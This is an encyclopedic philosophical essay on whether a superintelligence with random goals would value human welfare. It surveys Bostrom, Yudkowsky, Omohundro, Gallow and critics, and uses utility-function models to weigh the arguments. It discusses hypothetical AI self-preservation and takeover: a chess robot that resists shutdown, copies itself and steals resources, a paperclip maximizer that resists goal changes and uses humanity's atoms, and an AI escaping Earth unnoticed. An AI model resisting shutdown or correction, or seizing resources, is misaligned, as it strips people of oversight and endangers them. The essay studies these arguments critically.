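# Would a superintelligence with unknown, random goals value human welfare?

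## What the question asks

Writers on the philosophy of artificial intelligence have argued since the early 2000s about whether a superintelligent agent with random goals would value human welfare. A superintelligence here is an agent far better than any human at finding ways to achieve its goals. Suppose that one exists, and that nobody chose its goals or knows what they are. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, calls such an agent Sia and offers some guesses at its goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, putting the Nike symbol on the face of the Moon, or something too alien to describe in English. Suppose also that Sia is powerful enough to rearrange the matter on Earth more or less as it likes. The question is whether anything in its goals depends on how the people there fare and, if so, whether those people survive.

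In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers are competent, we can ask what they were trying to build. If it began as a copy of a human mind, we can expect it to keep some human motives. Otherwise, we can ask what an agent would have reason to do under a wide range of goals. Sia has no competent designer and was not copied from a human mind, so only the last method applies. That method requires a precise way to describe goals in general.

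### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is the usual way to represent a goal. It gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent acts to make the expected number as high as it can. For Sia, an outcome is a complete way the world could be, and a higher number means that world satisfies Sia's goals better. The numbers do not measure pleasure, and the goals need not be selfish. A person who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners has a utility function, and so does a machine that prefers more digits of pi to fewer.

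"Expected" matters because agents rarely know for certain what their actions will lead to. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here A is the act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which she gives a utility of 5. Without it, she gets wet if it rains (0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

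Suppose her ranking of the three outcomes stays the same and only the gaps between them change, so that dry and free has a utility of 8, dry and encumbered 4, and wet 2. Leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, while taking it has an expected utility of 4, so she should leave it. A utility function therefore records how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as which it prefers.

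A utility function has no meaningful zero. If we add 100 to every number in the first version, the walker compares 105 with 104 and still takes the umbrella. Multiplying every number by the same positive constant makes no difference either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rivals to the theory, compares this to measuring the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which gives different numbers. So the phrase "nonzero value", which comes up constantly in arguments about Sia, has to be a claim about differences: whether the number changes when human welfare changes, in which direction, and by how much compared with the effect of everything else. It cannot mean that Sia's utility function gives a world with happy humans a number other than zero, since we could make that true or false by shifting the scale.

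### Final value, instrumental value and two theses

An agent gives something final value when it values that thing for its own sake, or "as an end", as *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) puts it. It gives something instrumental value when it values that thing only as a means to what it values finally. An agent that wants digits of pi gives the digits final value and computers instrumental value. Agents can differ in which kind of value they give the same thing. Most people seem to value their own survival partly for its own sake. Bostrom points out that an artificial agent might give its survival no final value and still have reason to protect itself, because an agent that wants digits of pi, for example, can calculate more of them if it survives.

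Human welfare could have instrumental value for Sia too. People run power stations and make computer chips, and an agent that needs both has reason to keep those people healthy. Bostrom warns that this protection lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it. An agent that cares only about calculating digits of pi would stop cooperating with humanity as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying it, even though its goal had not changed. The dispute is therefore mostly about final value.

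Nearly everything written on the subject draws on two theses that Bostrom named and defined in that paper. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows for exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple mind may lack the memory for very complex motives, and an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely or equally easy to build into a machine, and accepting it does not commit anyone to a view about how often an agent like Sia would care for people.

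The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with widely different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers who are all going to different places but nearly all need to stop for fuel. Gallow, and David Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, both notice that Bostrom's wording leaves a gap between the claim that something would help an agent if it had it and the claim that the agent will pursue it. Gallow writes that a billion dollars would help him with most of his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he doesn't think the money is worth what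 he would have to give up to get it.

### Three readings of "nonzero value"

Someone who says that Sia would give humanity nonzero value might mean any of the following:

- *Dependence*: Sia's utility changes, up or down, when human welfare changes.
- *Positive weight*: other things equal, Sia's utility rises when human welfare rises.
- *Preservation*: humans live and do well in the outcome that Sia brings about.

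An agent can easily have one of these without the next. Suppose a man buys land with a frog pond on it, and the croaking keeps him awake. He has a stake in how the frogs are doing because he sleeps worse when they thrive, so his goals depend on their welfare, but he places no positive weight on it.

Suppose instead that he likes frogs. On some scale, he values a healthy pond at 3 and a house at 100. Having both would be worth 103 to him, but the pond lies on the only ground that will bear a house. The best outcome he can bring about is the house without the pond, at 100, so he drains the pond. His liking for frogs gave the pond positive weight, which would have decided the matter if everything else had been equal, but it wasn't enough to preserve the pond.

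An agent's attainable optimum is the outcome with the highest utility among those it can bring about. Whether the agent preserves something it gives positive weight depends on what that optimum contains. If moving the pond would lower the man's utility by 2, he would move it, since 101 beats 100. If it would lower his utility by 4, he would not. The size of his affection matters only relative to the utility he would lose by acting on it. A commenter on the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks an advanced civilization could spare humanity with far less than a trillionth of its resources, so even tiny preferences for or against human survival would settle the outcome. If that is right, the outcome depends heavily on whether the weight is positive or negative and hardly at all on its size.

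Preservation also requires more than survival. The man might satisfy his fondness for frogs by keeping a pair in a kitchen tank, which would not do much for the frogs. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a machine that likes conservation and keeps a version of humanity it has edited to suit its preferences. Such a machine values people of a sort, but it still fails the strongest reading of the question.

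An agent can also preserve others without giving their welfare any positive weight. A man who doesn't care about frogs might leave a pond alone because it keeps his cellar dry. The frogs then live well until he buys a pump. The people who supply Bostrom's pi calculator are in roughly the same position.

### What each side claims

One side argues that Sia would probably care about people in some way. The world is full of complex dynamical systems, which have many interacting parts and change over time. Forests, weather and economies are examples, and so is humanity. Random goals about such a world would probably give humanity some value, and in the more hopeful versions of the argument, even a little is enough to keep people alive.

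The other side argues that a superintelligence could achieve almost any goal better by taking the matter and energy that humans live on than by leaving people where they are. Arbital's *Random utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, states that the attainable outcome that a random utility function ranks highest is, with very high probability, morally no better than a universe full of paperclips.

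As they stand, these claims do not contradict each other. The argument from complex systems is mainly about dependence, or at most positive weight, while the argument from resources is against preservation. Sia could give people some weight and still clear them away, as the man did with the pond. The claims conflict only if someone adds a premise that extends an argument from one reading to another, for example that random goals are as likely to favour humans as to disfavour them, or that sparing humans would take few resources.

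### Unknown goals and random goals

Both sides also tend to switch between saying that nobody knows Sia's goals and saying that those goals are random. Gallow does this explicitly. He starts from an agent about whose desires "we know nothing at all", and then grants, for the sake of argument, that without careful planning we should think of those desires as a random sample from all possible desires. Many people would find this step natural, but it adds an assumption.

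A goal is unknown if we don't know what it is, and random if the process that produced it picks goals with certain probabilities. A goal can be either one without the other. If engineers drew a machine's goal by lottery and published the result, the goal would be random but known. If a company carefully trained a machine to run a hospital, then went bankrupt and lost its records, whoever found the machine wouldn't know its goal, even though that goal wasn't chosen at random.

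John D. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, shows the mistake in treating ignorance as if it were a random process. If you toss two fair coins independently, the physics of tossing gives two heads a probability of 1/4. If you know only that two coins are lying on display, you have no reason to favour heads over tails, but you also have no reason to give two heads a probability of 1/4. Perhaps the coins belong to a collector, who would very likely want visitors to see both sides, in which case one head and one tail is close to certain. You can assign probabilities to the toss because you know the mechanism behind it, but you don't know how the coins on display were arranged.

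Norton's other example, which he takes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is a book whose cover we have not seen. We have no more reason to think it red than not red, so we give red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue 1/2 each, and the three probabilities add up to more than 1. Arguments about Sia can make the same mistake. If we give a probability of 1/2 to Sia valuing human welfare because we know nothing about its goals, we must also give 1/2 to its wanting only paperclips and 1/2 to its wanting only digits of pi, and the three cannot all have that probability.

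A reasonable reply is that probability can measure how confident someone is and need not describe a physical process. Expected utility theorists often read it that way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A probability distribution over Sia's possible goals can then represent our own uncertainty, without implying that a random process chose them, and Gallow presents his distribution this way. This makes the argument coherent, but its conclusion now depends on how we distribute our confidence, which ignorance alone does not determine. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow named his way of spreading probabilities over desires as the place to object, and asked critics which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair question for anyone who says "random" without naming a distribution, because different distributions over utility functions can give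 different answers.

The difference between unknown and random goals matters most when someone applies a general result to a machine that people have built. Arbital's entry says that a random utility function is not the utility function of an agent picked at random from those that actually exist. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, reports the objection that human intentions, technical limits and training data will probably constrain the goals of real systems. The online essay *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that training cannot select a very capable system's goals, because such a system would pursue reward during training whatever it ultimately wanted. Whether or not this is correct, it is a claim about the process that produces goals, and an argument from unknown goals to random ones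 needs such a claim. Similarly, evidence that developers can train a machine to care about people would be good news about that machine, but it would not show what share of all possible goals include human welfare.

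## The case that random goals leave humans out, 2003 to 2014

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro built most of the case that a superintelligence with random goals would leave people out. Their texts contain two arguments that are easy to confuse. The small-target argument is that goals that include human welfare are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a random goal will almost certainly not include it. The atoms argument is that once an agent has a goal, it may have reason to harm people, because they are made of matter it could use and they might try to stop it.

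### Paperclips by mistake

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes what became the most famous example in the dispute, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. In this original version, the machine has its goal because a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake, not because the goal was random. Bostrom finds nothing implausible in a machine whose top goal is to serve humanity, and he thinks the choice is up to the designers.

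He also did not treat disaster as the likely result. He recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could help prevent other catastrophes, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. He thought that if a philanthropic superintelligence had enormous benefits to distribute, people would not need to argue over how to divide them, since even a tiny share would guarantee someone a very long and very good life.

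The example shows that a goal can be disastrous for people without mentioning them, but not how common such goals are. To judge that, we need some picture of the whole range of possible goals.

### The space of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) maps the possible kinds of minds. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much from one another. An ellipse around the dot contains minds that are smarter than ours but still recognizably people, and a larger region around that contains whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the map contains all other minds, including most possible AIs. Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

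Bostrom describes the space of possible minds in the same way in *The Superintelligent Will*. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains are nearly identical, so their minds are close together in that space. He expects even an alien to be more like us than an AI might be, because an alien would have evolved and would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring. An AI need not care about any of these, and might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom adds that such a mind would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This is a claim about engineering, and its truth doesn't depend on what share of possible minds have such goals.

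Yudkowsky calculates that there are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible minds, counting only those that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. Each one is a possible counterexample to a claim that all minds do something or that none do, so he concludes that we should avoid both kinds of claim. This rules out assuming that every intelligent mind would care about people, or that none would.

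The size of the space of possible minds doesn't settle what proportion of them would care about people. Suppose every string of a trillion bits is equally likely to be the mind we get, and a mind cares about people if and only if k particular bits have the right values. Then the share that cares is 1/2^k. If k is 10, that is about one mind in a thousand. If k is 1,000, it is about one in 10^301. Specifying all of human morality would presumably take a great many bits, but specifying a crude wish to keep some humans around might take far fewer. The share could also be different if some strings are more likely than others.

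### Why a near miss might be no better

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, so a random goal that happened to land close to human values would still not produce a good future. His examples are minds that have nearly everything right. One has every human value except boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care what the feelings are about, so it feels as if it has helped a friend without having helped anyone. A third makes real discoveries but has no consciousness to enjoy them with, though Yudkowsky is not sure that such a mind is possible. He allows that losing some other values would do less damage.

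These examples make it plausible that one omission can ruin a future, but they don't show how often a random goal would leave people out. Yudkowsky admits that he is stating a conclusion, and that his defence of it takes up three quarters of his earlier posts. He comes closest to giving a frequency when he says that the "vast majority" of possible expected utility maximizers would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best thing they had found.

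In the comments on the essay, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one person compares optimists to someone who expects a randomly chosen lottery ticket to win, and says it won't because of "big space, small target, poor aim". Another objects that the essay's central claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies an enumeration of the possible utility functions to sample from. A third makes the same objection to the words "vast majority". Both objections are right, because how likely a mind is to have a given value depends on the process that produced it. For example, one commenter gives an evolved alien species a medium chance of having something like human boredom, but gives a paperclip maximizer that arose from self-improving code a low chance.

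Yudkowsky's essay is also about whether the future would be worth anything, which is a separate question from whether people survive. A machine could keep everyone alive in a future he would call worthless, or it could kill everyone and then fill the galaxy with strange, happy, curious beings whose lives he would value.

Adding a goal may do less harm than leaving one out. Suppose a machine maximizes U + W, where U captures human values completely and W is an unrelated goal that always scores between 0 and 1. The outcome it chooses can fall short of the best attainable U by at most 1, because W could never make up for a larger loss. The post *On the fragility of values* concludes that the world will be good if 1 is a small amount on U's scale. According to the post, human values are fragile while someone is trying to define them, but reasonably robust once the utility function fully specifies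 them.

Writing human welfare into a machine's goals is hard even for someone who is trying. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an all-powerful genie that will enforce, literally and forever, whatever moral theory we give it. If we tell it to minimize human suffering, it finds a painless way to kill everyone. If we tell it to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. Both utility functions change with how people fare, so they pass the test of dependence, but neither achieves preservation. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a machine too powerful to stop could be disastrous if its goals differ from ours, but they don't say that its goals would be random.

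### The small-target argument in steps

Put together, these texts support the following argument. Every premise concerns utility functions, and none concerns the physical world.

1. *Utility functions:* those that give human welfare substantial final value are a tiny part of the space of possible utility functions.
2. *Utility functions:* greater intelligence does not move an agent's goals towards that part.
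3. *Utility functions:* the distribution from which the agent's goal comes does not favour that part either.

Conclusion: an agent with a random utility function very probably gives human welfare little or no final value.

The examples of fragility support a narrower version of premise 1, that utility functions containing complete human values are a tiny part of all possible ones. Utility functions that give people some weight are a larger class, and the texts say much less about how large it is.

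The orthogonality thesis supports premise 2. A critic might object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover that it ought to care about people and would therefore come to care, roughly as J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser expected. Bostrom first replies with David Hume's view that beliefs don't motivate anyone without a desire. He then argues that the thesis would hold even if Hume were wrong, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation from its moral beliefs, or might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs.

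Bostrom illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. On a Monday he would accept great suffering the next day to avoid mild pain on any other day. This may be irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

None of these writers says what distribution the goals are drawn from, so they leave premise 3 undefended. Ben Goertzel attacked it, arguing that nobody designs such systems at random.

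### Drives and atoms

Omohundro asked what a machine would do once it had a goal, and he chose a seemingly harmless goal as his example. In a talk in Memphis in March 2008, later published as a transcript (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he described a robot that only wants to play chess. He said that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He compared it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

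The robot protects itself because it can't play chess if someone turns it off. It protects its goal because its future self won't try to play chess if someone changes that goal. It also tries to acquire more space, time, matter and free energy, because these would help with almost any goal, including chess. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

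Omohundro assumed that such a machine would turn itself into an expected utility maximizer, because any other kind of agent can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. *AI prediction case study 5*, a later examination of his argument, identifies the claim that AIs will want to re-express their goals as a utility function as a key assumption. It also points out that some humans have no interest in improving themselves in Omohundro's sense. Bostrom also has doubts about the pressure to be consistent, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them.

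An agent could also use vast resources on a goal that seems to need few. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine has no reason to stop if checking sacrifices nothing it values and no other action has higher expected utility. Similarly, an agent that values only its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to build defences for it, and computers to work out how to run it better. All this would take little effort with self-copying probes, because the agent would only need to launch the first one.

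One exception, mentioned in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) writes that "most" goals require resources and that more resources "usually" allow better outcomes. Researchers relied on intuition to judge how many goals count as "most" until they built a formal model some years later.

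Neither the chess robot nor the paperclip machine is hostile to people. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky put the argument in the form many people now know: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. In a later version, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes, Yudkowsky explains it in terms of opportunity cost, since each person left alive means fewer paperclips. People could also interfere with the machine, but Bostrom is more cautious about this reason, writing in a footnote that humans "might constitute potential threats" but "certainly constitute physical resources".

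### The atoms argument, and what it takes from the other

In steps, the argument is:

1. *Utility functions:* the agent gives human survival and welfare little or no final value.
2. *Utility functions:* for almost any goal, the agent's utility is higher if it controls more matter and energy and nobody interferes.
3. *Physical world:* people's bodies, and the land, air and sunlight they depend on, are matter and energy that the agent could use, and people may try to stop it.
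4. *Physical world:* the agent can take these things for less than they are worth to it.

Conclusion: the agent takes them, and people do not survive.

The first premise of the atoms argument is the conclusion of the small-target argument. Readers can easily overlook this premise because the atoms argument is usually presented as working for any goal. Omohundro assumes it when he says that a machine acquiring resources does not "particularly a priori care about who you hurt", which is true of a chess robot but not of every possible agent.

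To see what the premise does, let g be the utility the agent would gain by taking what people live on and by being rid of their interference. Let c be the cost of doing so, including the loss of any useful work that people do for it. Let v be the final value it gives to people living and doing well. If these are its only two options, the agent clears people away when

g > c + v

If v is zero, the agent takes the Earth whenever the gain g is larger than the cost c, as when g is 5 and c is 1. An agent with the same opportunities that gave people a final value of 8 would leave them alone, because it would lose 9 to gain 5. It would still have reason to want resources, but would have to get them elsewhere. An agent's desire for resources therefore threatens people only if v is smaller than g − c, which the small-target argument is meant to show.

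The small-target argument in turn depends on the other argument to show that people would be harmed. By itself, it implies only that the machine would be indifferent to people, and an indifferent machine would have no reason to harm them unless it could gain something by doing so.

Premise 4 depends on how powerful the agent is. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that are indifferent to humans and could plausibly defeat them, but couldn't be confident of winning. He argues that a lower chance of winning would make such an AI less inclined to start a conflict, since its choice depends on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with that of fighting. This makes Omohundro's drives less alarming in a machine of moderate power, but not in Sia, which by assumption can rearrange the Earth as it likes.

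### Bostrom's hedges

Bostrom attached more conditions to the argument than people who repeat it usually do. His claim about unlimited resource acquisition applies to a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has technology that lets it expand using few resources. An agent without that technology may find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes, and others may have already taken everything within reach of an agent that arrives late. Even an unrivalled agent might avoid some technologies, either because it values abstaining from them or because it fears the consequences of becoming unstable.

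Bostrom also says a superintelligence might suspect it was living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. Its reasons for acting would then depend partly on what kind of simulation it thought it was in. He writes that strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend", and he doesn't say whether these reasons would be good or bad for people.

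His conclusions are correspondingly modest. He writes that we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share human values, or that one with a goal like calculating pi will not interfere with us. He also says it might be possible to build one that values human welfare. He warns against taking safety for granted but does not estimate the probability of extinction.

Two years later, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom drew a stronger conclusion from the same ideas. He added that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it control the world. Its final goals might not include anything human, and it would probably want as many resources as it could get. Since people are made of conveniently located atoms and depend on many other local resources, he concluded that humanity could easily become extinct soon afterwards,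 though he said the reasoning had loose ends.

### A critic who accepts most of it

Yudkowsky asked Caplan which of four claims he denied, and Caplan replied on his blog in March 2016. The first claim was the orthogonality thesis, including that AIs are not automatically nice. The second was instrumental convergence, including the point about atoms. The third was that AIs may well become more capable very quickly, end up far more capable than people, or both. The fourth was that the first three together make unfriendly AI a critical problem.

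Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He found the rest of the first claim too full of jargon to be sure about, but assumed it meant much the same. He agreed with the second claim. He rejected the third, and said that Robin Hanson, another economist, had won a debate with Yudkowsky about how fast AI would advance. He also denied that the fourth followed. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice, including humanity. He thought Yudkowsky needed to replace the first claim with the claim that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice to reach the conclusion. Caplan found this plausible, but only because governments would build such machines on purpose, and he didn't think the machines were any more frightening than the un-nice governments we already have.

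A commenter named John objected that if Caplan accepts the second claim, he has accepted that a machine can be dangerous without anyone intending it, because a paperclip maximizer needs no malice to use people's atoms. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the comments, asking whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximizer smarter than us would be harmless, that no such machine would become much smarter than us, or that nobody would build one except on purpose. Caplan had granted the point about atoms, so he could hardly give the first answer, and his rejection of fast progress fits the second.

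His complaint about the first claim is still a good one. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires some probability that an AI's goals will leave people out, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't give one because it is only about what is possible.

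## The case that random goals would still include humanity

One argument that random goals would include humanity starts from the contents of the world. The world has an enormous number of things a goal could cover, and people are involved in a great many of them, so a random goal might be unlikely to leave us out. The small-target argument starts instead from the range of possible goals, and its claim is that few of them mention people.

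### The argument from complex systems

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. If x_t is its state at time t, a rule F gives the next state:

x_{t+1} = F(x_t)

A pendulum is a simple dynamical system because two numbers, its angle and speed, describe its state. A dynamical system is complex when its state has many parts and each part changes in ways that depend on many of the others. In an economy, for example, the price of bread depends on wages, the harvest, the price of fuel and much else, and it affects most of them in turn.

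In its strongest form, the argument is:

1. *Physical world:* the world within Sia's reach consists largely of complex dynamical systems, so it takes a very large number of features to describe an outcome.
2. *Utility functions:* a random utility function depends on a great many of those features.
3. *Physical world:* human civilization is among the most complex systems within reach, so a great many features change when people's lives go better or worse.

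Conclusion: a random utility function very probably depends on human welfare.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, so this version is reconstructed from texts that each contain part of it. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an online essay written before GPT-5 came out, calls life on Earth and human civilization the largest known deposit of complexity, in contrast to stars and gas planets. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, another online essay, says that a superintelligence would recognize complex systems as valuable and preserve people for that reason. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, describes minds that develop in close contact with a complex environment. None of these texts says how probable different utility functions are, which the argument needs to reach its conclusion.

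### What the weighted sum shows

Suppose that n features describe an outcome o, and write f_i(o) for the amount of feature i it contains. The features might include the temperature of the Atlantic, the number of paperclips and how well people are doing. Sia's utility is a weighted sum of them:

U(o) = w_1 f_1(o) + w_2 f_2(o) + … + w_n f_n(o)

We make the goal random by drawing each weight independently from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If human welfare rises by one unit and nothing else changes, Sia's utility changes by w_h, the weight on human welfare.

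The probability that w_h is exactly zero is zero, because a bell curve assigns probability by the area under the curve, and there is no area above a single point. The chance that w_h falls between −0.01 and 0.01 is only about 0.8%, so even a weight very close to zero is unlikely. With this distribution, Sia's goals almost certainly depend on human welfare.

But the chance that w_h is positive is only one half, because the curve is the same on both sides of zero. In the other half of the draws, Sia counts human welfare as bad. The calculation therefore shows that Sia's goals depend on human welfare, but not that Sia values it positively. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in a footnote in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that picks up a slight preference about every concept it comes across, and say that without some bias towards things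 people speak well of, it would care about hell roughly as much as heaven.

An agent that puts a negative weight on human welfare could be worse for people than an indifferent one, which has no reason to hurt anyone more than its projects require. If w_h is negative, and a world of suffering people counts as having less welfare than a world with no people, then Sia would prefer the world of suffering people, provided that keeping them alive interferes little with Sia's other goals. So someone who accepts the bell curve should worry more about cruelty than someone who accepts the small-target argument.

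A defender could shift the curve so that the average weight on human welfare is one standard deviation above zero, which would make about 84% of draws positive. But the defender would need a reason why random goals should tend to favour human welfare. A simplicity prior, which gives more probability to goals with short descriptions, does not obviously provide one, because putting a minus sign in front of a utility function barely lengthens its description.

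A positive weight doesn't guarantee that people survive, either. Suppose the land and matter that people use would suit 99 other uses equally well, and we draw Sia's value for each of the 100 uses independently from the same probability distribution. Each use is equally likely to have the highest value, so people keep the land and matter in one draw out of a hundred. In about 49 draws out of a hundred, Sia gives people positive weight but still clears them away for a use it values more.

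The sum also treats each feature separately, though most people's preferences don't work that way. An agent's liking for humans might interact with its other preferences, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a machine that edits the people it keeps. We can represent this by adding terms for pairs of features, such as w_hj f_h(o) f_j(o), where f_h is human welfare and f_j is some other feature. The value of a unit of welfare is then w_h plus the sum of w_hj f_j(o) over the other features, which can be positive or negative depending on how Sia arranges the rest of the world.

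### Goals that ignore most of the world

The bell curve also excludes the agents that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A paperclip maximizer gives a positive weight to one feature and exactly zero to all the others, a combination that has zero probability under the bell curve. The calculation therefore assumes that Sia isn't indifferent to anything. It gives the same answer for any other feature, however simple, such as the grains of sand on Boracay, so it doesn't yet depend on the complexity of human civilization.

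We can allow for indifference by giving each weight some probability of being exactly zero. Suppose each weight is zero with probability 1 − q and comes from the bell curve with probability q. Sia's goals now depend on human welfare with probability q and favour it with probability q/2. If q is one in a million, Sia almost certainly doesn't care about people, which is the conclusion of the small-target argument. If q is 1, we have the original model again. We can't determine q from the mathematics alone.

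Complexity starts to matter once many of the weights are zero. Suppose Sia's goal covers k features, picked at random, and one feature in a hundred changes when people's lives go better or worse. The chance that the goal covers at least one of those features is about

1 − 0.99^k

An improvement in people's lives will raise some of the features the goal covers and lower others, and each feature has a weight drawn from the bell curve. The total effect on Sia's utility is therefore as likely to be negative as positive, so the goal is half as likely to favour human welfare as to depend on it at all.

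| Features the goal covers (k) | Chance that it depends on human welfare | Chance that it favours human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

By comparison, if only one feature in a million depends on a particular boulder's condition, a goal that covers 100 features has about a 0.01% chance of depending on the boulder. This seems to be the best version of the argument, because it gives a reason to expect that a random goal would depend on complex systems even if it covered only a small part of the world.

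The argument works only if k is large, which is what premise 2 asserts. An agent that wants digits of pi has a k of about 1, even if it lives in a complicated world. The figure of one feature in a hundred is also only an illustration. The share of features that involve people depends on how we list them, and would be large if we went through the dictionary but minute if we listed the position of every atom within Sia's reach.

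Another problem is that a goal can depend on people without giving them final value, because nearly everything in a complex system affects nearly everything else. A goal about the temperature of the Atlantic, for example, depends to some extent on what people burn. But it gives people only instrumental value, positive or negative, and Sia could heat or cool the ocean without them. To give people final value, a goal has to cover features that are part of their lives. This seems more likely if the goal is about universe histories, which are complete descriptions of everything that happens over time, than if it is only about a final result, such as how many paperclips there are at the end.

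### People as a source of information

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that people would be useful to a superintelligence with any goal, so its case doesn't depend on what a random goal covers. According to the essay, an agent becomes more intelligent by compressing the world, which means finding short descriptions of large amounts of data. It learns nothing new about the world from its own simulations, just as a program that plays chess against itself only works out the consequences of rules it already has. To learn more, it needs complexity from outside, and human civilization is the best source available.

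The essay's example is a paperclip maximizer that might one day meet a screwdriver maximizer spreading through space from the opposite direction. Any pattern in human civilization could help in that contest, so destroying humanity would destroy training data. The machine would also learn more from people it hadn't disturbed. It might therefore leave Earth quietly, take resources from elsewhere and keep watching, and people might never find out that it had escaped.

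The idea that any agent would want knowledge is older than this essay. In a 2006 lecture, *Ethics for Machines*, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall said that a machine that rationally updates its picture of the world will always value knowledge, whatever its other goals. The essay adds that the machine would find this knowledge in people.

A commenter on the essay asked how likely it was that a flourishing society of happy humans would be the best of all the ways to arrange molecules to produce interesting surprises. The commenter suggested that a superintelligence might learn more by forcing people to be creative, engineering a more compliant species, or building a carefully designed chaotic machine. The author replied that interference contaminates the data, much as training a language model on another model's output does.

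This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion about forced labour, since a society that Sia ran would partly reflect Sia. It is a weaker answer to the chaotic machine, which might surprise even its builder. It would also protect people only from Sia, since it implies that Sia would not step in to stop a war or a plague. The essay compares humanity to the silver mine at Potosí, presumably to reassure readers, but the comparison is less reassuring because the Spanish worked that mine with forced labour.

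In the condition for clearing people away, g > c + v, the information that people provide is part of c, which is what Sia gives up by removing them. This information protects them only while what remains to be learned is worth more to Sia than the matter they use, and a superintelligence presumably learns fast. The essay cites the environmental movement, the protection of the Nicobar islanders from outside contact, and the sterilizing of Mars probes as evidence that advanced agents come to preserve complexity. But these are all things that humans do, perhaps because of human values.

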